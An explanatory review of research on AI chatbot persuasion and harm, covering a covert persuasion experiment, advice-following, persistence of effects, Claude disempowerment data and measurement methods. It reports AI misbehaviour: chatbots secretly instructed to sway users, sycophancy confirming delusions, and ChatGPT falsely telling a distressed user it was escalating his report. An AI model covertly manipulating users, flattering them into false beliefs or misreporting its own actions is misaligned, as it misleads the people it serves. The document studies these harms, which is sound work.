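*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions close to ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot service with web search and voice, running on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. For four weeks, the researchers paid them to use the service for tasks such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to it and trust it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups.

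For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot was supposed to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs or taxes. The other 1,738 people used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, 632 of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, the kind survey experiments use, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

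| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in views on basic income, in standard deviations | 0.034 (just below 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a yes-or-no measure | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical length of the passages on basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

(The ranges are 95 percent intervals. The yes-or-no measure counts support for $1,500 a month as a yes and everything else as a no.)

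The interval for the covert effect touches zero. The one-sided test that Velez and colleagues registered in advance gives a p-value of 0.025, but seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no detectable effect. We therefore can't be sure that the covert argument had any effect, but we can be much more confident that any effect was small, since even the top of the interval is less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

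The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across the subject at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to the service's daily digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, 60 percent had seen at least one mention. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching this level would otherwise have taken 11 more weeks. All three groups got the new features, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the result no longer shows the effect of the secret instruction alone. The researchers also paid people $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, so exposure in ordinary use would probably be lower still.

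Basic income was also a favourable subject, because few Americans have firm views on it and it is easy to bring up. On this service, 1.8 percent of conversations were about economic problems, compared with 0.3 percent about immigration and 0.04 percent about abortion. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01 percent the user asked for a voting recommendation.

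A kind of conversation that is rare overall can still involve many users. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 80 in eight weeks. If each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of being about an election, about a third of such users would discuss one at least once. The real share is probably lower, because people interested in politics return to it repeatedly. By the same reasoning, up to 0.8 percent would ask how to vote, or up to 800,000 people out of a hundred million users.

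### The effect on people who saw the message

The 0.034 is an intention-to-treat effect, so it averages over everyone assigned to the covert chatbot, including the 40 percent who never saw a mention of basic income. Including them preserves the random assignment. People who saw a mention tended to be those who talked about work and money, and they may differ from the average person in the control group. The average over everyone also estimates how far opinion would move if a company secretly added this instruction to its chatbot.

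To find out what the mentions did to people who saw them, we can split the average into two parts:

0.034 = 0.60 × effect on people who saw a mention + 0.40 × effect on people who did not

If assignment to the covert chatbot could affect people only through mentions of basic income, the second part is zero. The effect on those who saw a mention is then 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations.

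That assumption could be wrong. A chatbot with instructions to promote basic income might also describe unemployment or automation more gloomily without naming the policy. This would have affected people who saw no mention too, and 0.057 would overstate the effect of a mention. Velez and colleagues' own estimate, which needs a similar assumption, is slightly higher at 0.068, with an interval from 0 to 0.136. They count only people with whom the chatbot argued its assigned side, and assignment raised that share by 51 percentage points. When the chatbot was supposed to oppose basic income, it often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits, so mentioning the policy did not always amount to much of an argument against it.

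Low exposure explains less than a factor of two in the roughly tenfold gap between covert and open persuasion. If a mention had been as effective as the open conversation, the covert group as a whole would have moved by 0.60 × 0.36, or about 0.22 standard deviations, but it moved by only 0.034. The remaining factor of about six reflects a smaller effect on the people who did see the message.

The covert message was short and appeared in conversations about something else. Its effect also had time to fade, since a covert mention might have been weeks old by the final survey, while the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for basic income in the last 24 hours, the intention-to-treat effect was 0.099. The estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14, still only two fifths of the open conversation's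 effect. These people were not randomly selected, but the pattern suggests that fading explains some of the difference.

Velez and colleagues also looked for signs that more persuasive conversations had a larger effect. They used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest had 0.8. The effect was no larger for people with more predicted openings.

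This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't matter. People in the covert group had about 1.2 persuasive conversations on average and moved by 0.034, or about 0.03 per conversation. If every conversation added the same amount, the top third should have moved only about 0.03 further than the bottom third, or very roughly 0.015 for each standard deviation of predicted openings. The interval for the change per standard deviation runs from −0.045 to 0.038, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect that builds up with every mention, though it would have detected one in which each mention had as much effect as an open conversation.

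### When the user asks for advice

Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring up its political message. A user who asks which of two funds to buy has already raised the subject, wants an answer and may act on it that evening. The same is true of shopping. Everyone in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment had come for a book, so the chatbot could promote a sponsored one in every conversation. Velez and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence about hidden political messages in unrelated conversations, but weak evidence about what happens when people ask a chatbot to help them decide.

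*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20 percent of chatbot users regularly ask for personal advice. In the paper's experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2,302 British adults each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95 percent came back two to three weeks later to report what they had done and how they were.

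Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Participants were more likely to follow it if the chatbot had personal information about them (77.7 percent versus 73.6 percent). The researchers also had a language model rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice was. People followed more than 60 percent of the high-stakes advice and showed no clear sign of being more cautious about it than about trivial suggestions.

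The 75.6 percent includes people who would have done the same thing anyway, so it doesn't measure influence. In the control group, 59.5 percent said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions, which were mostly about hobbies. All of these figures are self-reported, and some people may have wanted to give the answer they thought the researchers hoped for. An experiment could measure influence directly by having the chatbot randomly recommend one of two reasonable options, then checking weeks later which one people had chosen.

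Following the advice did not leave people measurably better or worse off than the control group. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to −0.02 on a combined well-being score (interval −0.07 to 0.04). In every group, about 6 to 8 percent of people had moved into the range that suggests clinical depression or anxiety. People who said they had followed the advice reported larger gains in well-being than those who had not, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who were ready to make changes both followed the advice and felt better.

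These results are reassuring about one ordinary conversation with a chatbot that is trying to help, but they don't show what would happen if the chatbot had a hidden aim. The researchers had a second model screen every reply and replace any that looked harmful. Without this filter, about 1 percent of participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. We can't judge from well-being after three weeks whether somebody was right to change careers, since the benefits and drawbacks may take years to appear. Because the control group also talked to a chatbot, Luettgau and colleagues can't say whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

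On high-stakes subjects such as medicine, people may make bad decisions even when nobody has persuaded them of anything. The Oxford Internet Institute describes a study in which people often didn't know what information a chatbot needed to give accurate medical advice. The chatbot's replies mixed good and poor recommendations, which people struggled to tell apart. Neither a test of the model's persuasiveness nor a count of its manipulative cues would detect these failures.

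### How long the effects last

About two months before the 2024 election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). More than 2,300 people took part in conversations of about six minutes, according to the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. People who talked to a chatbot supporting the candidate they opposed moved towards that candidate by an average of roughly 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale. More than a month later, 84 percent of participants answered the questions again.

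*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary that Nature published alongside the study, reports that roughly a third of the effect persisted. That figure comes from comparing each person's change right after the conversation with her change at the follow-up:

change at follow-up = constant + b × immediate change + c × starting rating + error

Lin and colleagues found that b was 0.34 and took this as the share of the effect that remained. They had chosen this method in advance because a small effect is hard to detect once it has faded. In their simulations, b always matched the true share.

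But the simulations treated every immediate change as a real change of mind. Suppose instead that the chatbot persuaded nobody, and people's answers just varied randomly from one time to the next. Someone whose first answer happened to be too low would probably give a higher one both after the conversation and a month later. Both changes from her first answer would be upward, although her opinion had never moved. If the random error were the same size each time and small compared with the differences between people, b would be just under 0.5, even with no effect to persist. Lin and colleagues argue that outside events are unlikely to have distorted the result, since only about eight minutes separated the first two answers, but this doesn't address random error in the answers themselves.

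The randomised comparison avoids this problem. At the follow-up, the difference in candidate preference between people who had talked to the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots was 26 percent of the original difference and not statistically distinguishable from zero. People who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her, almost the same gap as at the start, but the initial gap in intentions to vote for Trump had disappeared. A third of the effect may well have persisted, but the experiment is too small to rule out that the effect disappeared entirely.

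Other randomised comparisons show more clearly how effects fade. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to talk with a chatbot that either praised social media's effects on mental health or gave a balanced account of them, then surveyed the participants repeatedly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, an initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. The table also includes the one-month result from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

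| Subject of the conversation | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | 3 weeks | 58% |
| British political issues (*The Levers*) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| American presidential candidates | Over 1 month | 26%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Social media | 9 weeks | 16%, not distinguishable from zero |
| British political issues (*AI out-persuades*) | 5–10 months | 14% |

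These experiments differ too much to give a single rate of decay, but together they suggest that about half of the effect disappears within a month and most of it within a few months. An exception is *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), in which a chatbot persuaded people to judge certain acts less harshly. Their average rating of the acts' immorality fell from 7.49 to 7.10 right after the conversation and was 6.97 two weeks later. The study was small, so the researchers may have failed to detect some fading.

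Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after their main experiment, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. This is unfortunate, because the survey could also have measured how long the open conversation's effect lasted. If about 40 percent of that effect had remained, it would have fallen from 0.36 to about 0.14.

Whether a fading effect matters depends on when people act. A conversation that moves a voter by 4 points in August may have moved her by only 1 by the November election. But for purchases and other decisions that people make once, the immediate effect is often the one that matters. A user who buys an expensive fund on the evening of the conversation goes on paying the fees after she has forgotten the chatbot's arguments. In the charity experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence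 from a £1 bonus. Four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new request for money, but the charity still had the first donations.

### Whether repeated use builds trust or wariness

Effects that fade can still add up if people keep having the conversations. Suppose a monthly conversation always moves a user by 10 points, and 40 percent of any shift remains a month later. Her total shift is 14 points after the second conversation and 15.6 after the third, and it levels off at 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 16.7. Fading would limit the total even if she never tired of the arguments. The limit would be higher if she came to trust the chatbot more with each conversation, and lower if she became suspicious of it.

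There is some evidence that trust in a chatbot grows with repeated use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had people talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. The 992 who finished came to rate it as more competent and useful, feel closer to it, and be more willing to take its advice. But everyone had five sessions, so the researchers couldn't compare them with people who had only one. About one in ten participants dropped out, and they may have liked the chatbot less.

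Personalisation didn't always make people more willing to take advice. Two of the three groups used chatbots instructed to personalise their advice. After the first session, these groups were less willing to take the advice than people with an ordinary chatbot, though the gap narrowed for those whose chatbot had a profile based on a survey. Luettgau and colleagues found that personal information made people slightly more likely to follow advice, but they asked people weeks later what they had done, while Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues asked people right after each session how receptive they felt.

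Companion chatbots are a more extreme case, because users talk to them often and may come to regard them as friends. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a chatbot that sought a relationship with its users made them feel better in the moment than one that avoided it. This boost shrank with repeated sessions, but users' attachment persisted. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a popular companion service, for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. Only 37 percent of participants answered the second survey, and the study didn't assign anyone a companion, so other differences between users could explain the result. Neither study tested whether a companion can talk its users into a bad decision. If attachment makes people more trusting, experiments in which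 an unfamiliar chatbot gives advice once would underestimate the risk.

Repeated persuasion can also make users wary. The covert chatbot in the basic income experiment limited its persuasion to a sentence or two at a time, but its users still rated it as more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group rated theirs. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were each only about 0.12 standard deviations, and the covert group trusted and used the service about as much as everyone else during the eight weeks. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade more openly to have a large effect, and would then risk losing customers and attracting regulators. This argument is strongest for unsolicited political messages. Shoppers expect recommendations, so they have less reason to be suspicious of them.

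Wariness doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions either. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that a chatbot is less persuasive when people believe it is politically biased. Their chatbot's task was to correct misconceptions about economics, and it had instructions not to deceive anyone, so the people who resisted it were more likely to keep believing something false.

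## What records of real conversations show about harm

Companies that run chatbots have records of millions of conversations with people outside any experiment, many of whom had real decisions to make. When Anthropic (2026) let outside researchers study its usage data, a Stanford group analysed roughly 250,000 conversations. In more than half, people were delegating consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. But the records usually end before any consequences occur. When Anthropic launched a tool for interviewing users, it acknowledged that its earlier analysis covered only what happened within conversations, not what people did with Claude's replies.

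### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, to find out how often a conversation might disempower a user. By "disempower" they mean move her towards false beliefs, value judgments that are not really her own, or actions that conflict with her values. For example, a chatbot might convince someone that a forest due for clearance is only scrubland, or pressure her into putting jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife. She might also send the council a chatbot-drafted comment that misstates her position.

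A transcript rarely shows what a user values or what she did next. The researchers therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could disempower the user. They compare it to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about her illness. This creates the potential for disempowerment, but a doctor who acts in the patient's interest does not disempower her.

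To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations. One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as coding help, which left about 110,000. A stronger model then rated each from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of potential. The table gives approximate rates among all 1.5 million conversations. Most of these rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Kind of potential | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
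|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions, in several areas of life, to Claude | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Sharma and colleagues point out that even at low rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was concentrated in personal subjects. It appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

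Claude had no hidden goal in these conversations, so the ratings are not counts of manipulation. Reality distortion most often came from sycophancy, when Claude emphatically agreed with what users already suspected. The ratings for values and actions depend largely on what the user does. A conversation in which a user asks Claude to decide everything for her is rated severe even if the decisions suit her. If she asks only once which of two funds to buy, and Claude gives an accurate but one-sided answer in favour of the worse one, the rating would probably be low.

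### Signs that the potential became real

Sharma and colleagues then checked the conversations with moderate or severe potential for actualised disempowerment, meaning evidence that disempowerment had occurred. They used a different test for each kind of disempowerment.

A conversation counted as reality distortion if the user said it had convinced her of something false or made her surer of it, even if she neither acted on the belief nor regretted it. Action distortion required her to say that she had done something because of Claude, and to express regret or resentment about it. A plan to act didn't count. Value judgment distortion required her to adopt a value from Claude and later disown it.

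They found actualised reality distortion in 0.048 percent of all conversations (roughly 720 in the sample) and actualised action distortion in 0.018 percent (roughly 270). They found no actualised value judgment distortion.

The 720 cases are mainly evidence of changed beliefs, the third link in the five-link chain, although some of these users also ended relationships, filed documents or confronted supposed conspirators. In the 270 action cases, users typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". By their own account, Claude had changed what they did for the worse.

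Regret is a fallible benchmark, though. The action category also includes users who regret relying on Claude so much, which is different from regretting a particular bad decision.

In the reality cases, the model had to classify whether the user's new belief was false, often without the means to check. Potential distortion most often concerned what another person was thinking or feeling. If Claude tells a user that her boyfriend is manipulating her and she becomes convinced, nobody can tell from her side of the story alone whether she has been misled or has come to understand him.

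False alarms could also account for a large share of the cases. About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe potential for reality distortion. If the model wrongly flagged a changed belief in one in ten of them, all 720 cases could be mistakes. For action distortion, an error rate of one in fifty would be enough to account for every case. The researchers had adjusted their instructions until the model's labels matched their own on a handful of real examples. They argue that a model prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious ones when they searched for those examples. This makes a very high error rate unlikely, but a handful of examples can't rule out a rate of one in fifty.

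### Harmed users who are satisfied

Users can give Claude's replies a thumbs up or thumbs down, which also shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues applied their classifiers to more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. About 80 percent of the ratings were positive. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average. This was true across subjects, so the difference can't be explained only by people enjoying conversations about relationships more than conversations about code.

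Users also rated conversations with actualised reality distortion above average, but rated those with actualised value judgment or action distortion below average. This difference follows largely from the definitions, so it is poor evidence that people object once they have acted. Regret is part of the test for the value and action cases, and people who regret something are likely to rate it badly. In the reality cases, one sign was that the user thanked Claude for opening their eyes, and grateful users are likely to rate the conversation well.

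The ratings for potential don't have this problem, but users may give them too early. A user who approves of a draft message to her sister may not have sent it yet, let alone seen the reply. If Claude has convinced another user that she has a rare disease, she has no reason to complain until a doctor tells her otherwise.

Training models on such ratings could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, software used in training chatbots that scores replies by how much people are expected to like them. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Choosing from more replies did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones, so selecting by the model's scores did little to encourage or discourage them.

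### What the transcripts leave out

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows what users would have done without Claude. The researchers say that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. In 22 percent of cases, users mentioned also looking for help elsewhere.

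Comparing users doesn't establish whether Claude caused the harm. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of actualised disempowerment were more common among vulnerable users and those attached to Claude. Vulnerable people may be easier to harm, but people in a crisis also have more chances to make bad decisions, whatever Claude tells them. They may also write longer conversations, which give a classifier more opportunities to find these signs.

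The researchers also analysed each conversation separately, so their count misses users who followed Claude's advice and regretted it but never said so, or said so only in a new conversation. If one in ten users who regretted an action returned to the same conversation to say so, the true rate would be about 1 in 560 instead of 1 in 5,600. Sharma and colleagues therefore describe their figures as probably a lower bound. That is reasonable if there are few false alarms, but false alarms would make the figures too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

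### The arithmetic of rare harms

Two invented calculations, which are not from the study, show why such rare events are hard to measure. In the first, a detector looks for something that happens in 1 in 6,000 conversations. It catches 95 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. In 6,000 conversations, it will on average find 0.95 real cases and raise about 300 false alarms:

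0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 5,999) ≈ 0.003

Only about 0.3 percent of its flags are correct, or roughly one in 317.

The classifier that Sharma and colleagues used must have a much lower false alarm rate than this. It rated action distortion as severe in only 1 in 6,000 conversations, so its false alarm rate for that rating can't be more than about 1 in 6,000. But even a rate of 1 in 12,000 would mean that about half of its severe ratings were wrong. To be reasonably sure that the rate was lower than that, someone would have to read about 36,000 harmless conversations without finding one false alarm. The researchers had human labels for 50 conversations. It would take much less work to read a few hundred of the flagged conversations and count how many deserved the flag, but this requires the users' permission.

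The second calculation is about experiments. Suppose that 1 in 6,000 users suffers some serious harm, and researchers want to know whether a new version of a chatbot doubles that rate. By the formula used earlier for yes-or-no outcomes, they need about 140,000 people per arm:

7.84 × (1/6,000 + 2/6,000) / (1/6,000)² ≈ 141,000

They would then expect about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other.

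That assumes they can identify every case correctly. The detector from the first calculation would instead flag about 5.015 percent of one group and 5.030 percent of the other, and they would need about 33 million people in each group to detect that difference. For rare harms, a more accurate way of finding out what happened to people can help far more than a bigger sample.

### Asking users what happened

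The simplest improvement is to survey people some weeks after a flagged conversation and compare them with similar people whose conversations were not flagged. This needs far fewer people than a trial because flagging already selects an unusual group. If 20 percent of flagged users and 10 percent of the others regretted a decision, about 200 answers from each group would be enough to detect the difference. Severe action distortion potential occurs in 1 in 6,000 conversations, so a company would need 1.2 million conversations to find 200 cases, or 3.6 million to get 200 answers if only a third of people replied.

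The two groups would have to be alike before the flagged exchange, including in how distressed they were and how long they had been talking. Researchers can match them only on what they can measure, so the comparison would be suggestive but not conclusive. People whose lives have gone badly wrong may also be the least likely to answer.

Companies already have some of what they need to run follow-ups with users. Anthropic has proposed interviewing people after they receive guidance from Claude, and its terms for such interviews allow it to combine people's answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use. Outsiders can run follow-ups without a company's help, as *Living with AI Companions* did by inviting only users who had agreed to further contact.

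A message saying "we noticed your conversation about your husband" would alarm most people, and could endanger someone whose husband reads her email. The company could send the same general invitation to flagged and unflagged users, so that receiving one doesn't reveal whether a user was flagged. But it would still have to keep a record linking named people to conversations that a classifier labeled delusional or desperate. Users should be able to refuse this before the company creates the record.

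So far, researchers have mostly avoided following individuals in order to protect their privacy. According to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), Anthropic's researchers looked only at groups of conversations in an earlier study, and acknowledged that this made emotional dependency hard to study. In the pilot for outside researchers, people outside the company saw only categories and percentages, not conversations. Anthropic admits that this makes classification errors hard to catch.

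### Linking chats to other records

People can also donate their chat histories. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the logs of 19 people, collected through a survey for those who believed that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. An ethics board approved the study. Journalists referred some of the participants, and the journalists' reporting corroborated the events described in those participants' logs.

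Logs like these can show how a delusion develops over weeks, which a single conversation can't. But everyone in the study was included because something had gone wrong, so it can't show how often that happens. To measure that, researchers would have to recruit people before knowing how things turn out, and include the many for whom nothing goes wrong.

If donors also shared financial or medical records, researchers would depend less on what donors remember or regret. A brokerage statement would show whether the investor who was given a false deadline bought the fund with the higher fees, even if she never noticed them. Medical records could show that a patient stopped taking a drug soon after a chatbot cast doubt on it. Researchers would still need a comparison group to find out whether the patient would have stopped anyway.

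Donation raises problems that a consent form can't fully solve. A chat history may contain a friend's diagnosis or a partner's private messages, and those people have not agreed to share them. Combining the history with records of purchases and hospital visits makes the donor easy to identify even without her name. Researchers could let donors delete conversations first, but people would probably delete the most embarrassing ones, which may matter most. A person in crisis may be unable to consent. One user in the study of delusional spirals died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, so someone else must have donated the log.

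### Varying the chatbot at random

A company that is about to change its chatbot could give the new version to a random half of its users first. The other half would be the missing comparison group. The 280,000 people in the calculation above are too many for most academic experiments, but they are less than 0.3 percent of the users of a service with 100 million.

In the examples available, everyone got the change at about the same time, or users chose whether to adopt it. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some people grieved when an update changed their AI companion's personality. In the outside researchers' pilot, Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, a sample from just before and after a new Claude model's release to compare. But other things change over time too. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential in rated conversations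 rose sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released two new models. The researchers don't attribute the rise to the models, because it continued for months and users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

Anthropic had a good opportunity for such a test when it trained a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, to be less sycophantic about relationships. In tests based on real conversations, the model was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor. If Anthropic had given the new model to some volunteers at random and surveyed all the volunteers a month later, it could have learned whether less sycophancy helped people's relationships, although other differences between the models might have contributed to any effect.

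Data on the outcome would have to come from outside the chats. If one version of a chatbot brings users back more often, they will have more chances to say they regret something, and that version will look more harmful even if it isn't.

Companies routinely test new versions of their products on users, usually with no consent beyond a clause in the terms of service. That is hard to defend when the test concerns people's marriages or savings and the company suspects that one version is worse. Asking for volunteers would be fairer, though volunteers may differ from other users. Either way, the company should test only versions it would be willing to release to everyone, and stop early if one group is clearly doing worse.

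### Reporting incidents

Doctors in many countries can report suspected drug side effects to a regulator, which looks for patterns across thousands of reports. A similar scheme for chatbots would let users, relatives and doctors report suspected harm, ideally to a body independent of the companies that make them.

The case of Allan Brooks shows why a scheme for reporting harm should not depend on the chatbot. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses over a million words of Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged his belief that the world's fate was in his hands. When Brooks realised this and asked to report it, ChatGPT falsely claimed that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review. Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the transcripts.

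Automatic flags do little good if nobody has time to follow them up. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, the small group at OpenAI that searches millions of ChatGPT messages can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

Incident reports can reveal a new kind of harm quickly, but they can't show how common it is, because many cases go unreported and press coverage prompts more reports. They would be more informative if companies also published how many people used each version of a chatbot. Reporting can also violate users' privacy. A worried mother might send in her adult son's conversations without asking him, and people who fear this may stop confiding in a chatbot, or in anyone. A reporting scheme could first accept a description of the event and ask for the transcript only with the user's permission.

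### Case reports and lawsuits

A single well-documented case can prove, without a control group, that something is possible. Brooks's transcripts prove that ChatGPT made false promises to a distressed user. Cases can also reveal harms that researchers hadn't thought to look for. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who told the chatbot, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts before she died at 29.

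Her story shows that a chatbot can be the only confidant of someone in danger. We can't know from it whether she would have lived if ChatGPT had not existed, because she might have told a person who could have helped, or nobody. We also can't learn from deaths alone how many people a chatbot has persuaded to seek help, since newspapers seldom report on people who recovered.

Lawsuits can produce better evidence than most researchers can get, because courts can order a company to hand over its records and can question its staff under oath. But a complaint contains only one side's allegations, and many cases settle before a court decides what happened. If a case reaches judgment, a civil court typically asks whether the company's conduct more likely than not caused the harm.

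Even an excellent experiment may not answer that question. As with the five investors described earlier, it may give only a wide range for the share of bad purchases that a false deadline caused. The court would need evidence about the particular customer, such as a message she sent that afternoon saying she was going to buy the cheaper fund.

Lawyers also tend to choose cases with large losses and clear records. A customer who overpays $50 a year in fees is unlikely to notice, and hiring a lawyer would cost her more than she could recover. A chatbot could therefore cost a million customers a total of $50 million a year without any of them suing. They could sue together, but only after someone had found the pattern.

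## What an effect size says about a model's capability

Chat records and court cases concern models that people already use. Companies and regulators also need to know, before a new model is released, how much influence someone could gain by using it. That depends on the model's capability, meaning what it can do when someone sets it up well for a task. An outcome study measures only the average effect of one model, with one prompt, on one group of people, for certain topics, compared with one alternative.

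Effect sizes are better evidence that a model can persuade people than that it can't. A large effect in a well-run study shows that the model can persuade people at least that much in that setting, but a small effect may mean only that nobody gave the model the right instructions.

### Ranking two models

Suppose model A moves opinions by 12 points in one study and model B moves them by 9 points in another. Model A may just have had an easier audience or topic. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across ten policy issues. The lead was 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was fairly low for the sample and 3.7 among those whose initial agreement was fairly high. Similar differences in topic or audience could easily produce the 3-point gap between A and B.

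To rank models A and B fairly, researchers should randomly assign people from the same pool to one or the other, with the same topics, time limits and questions. If both models get the same prompt, it may suit one better than the other. Giving each model its own best prompt comes closer to measuring capability, but choosing the prompt with the highest estimated effect can overstate that effect. If eight prompts are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, the highest estimate will on average be about 2.8 points too high. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the prompt with one group of people and measuring its effect on another.

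Refusals can also make a model look less persuasive than it is. If a model moves people by 12 points when it complies but refuses half of the time, and its refusals change nobody's mind, its average effect is about 6 points, the same as that of a model that never refuses and moves people by 6 points. The first model is more dangerous when used by someone who knows how to get around its refusals. It is better to report the refusal rate next to the effect than to drop the refused conversations from the analysis, because the model may refuse mostly with certain kinds of people.

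Further training can change the ranking too. Gausen describes a study of 77,000 people in which larger models were more persuasive, but extra training raised small, openly available models to the level of the best ones. A weak result for a model that anyone can download is therefore poor evidence of how persuasive a determined group could make it.

### AI against expert persuaders

The most thorough comparison of AI with skilled humans is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google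 and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

The researchers recruited more expert human persuaders as the research went on. They began with 132 ordinary Prolific workers. They also ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 workers and invited roughly the top tenth, of whom 87 took part. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and earned more for persuading better, with £1,000 for the best. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

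| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI's leads of 4.6 and 4.1 points are not quite comparable, because the first is based on AI's average over three experiments and the second on only the experiment with the coached debaters. Compared with AI in their own experiment, the debaters were 6.0 points behind before coaching.

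For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could read its prompt, see how far each of their conversations had moved people, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. No individual persuader in the first two experiments was reliably better than the AI.

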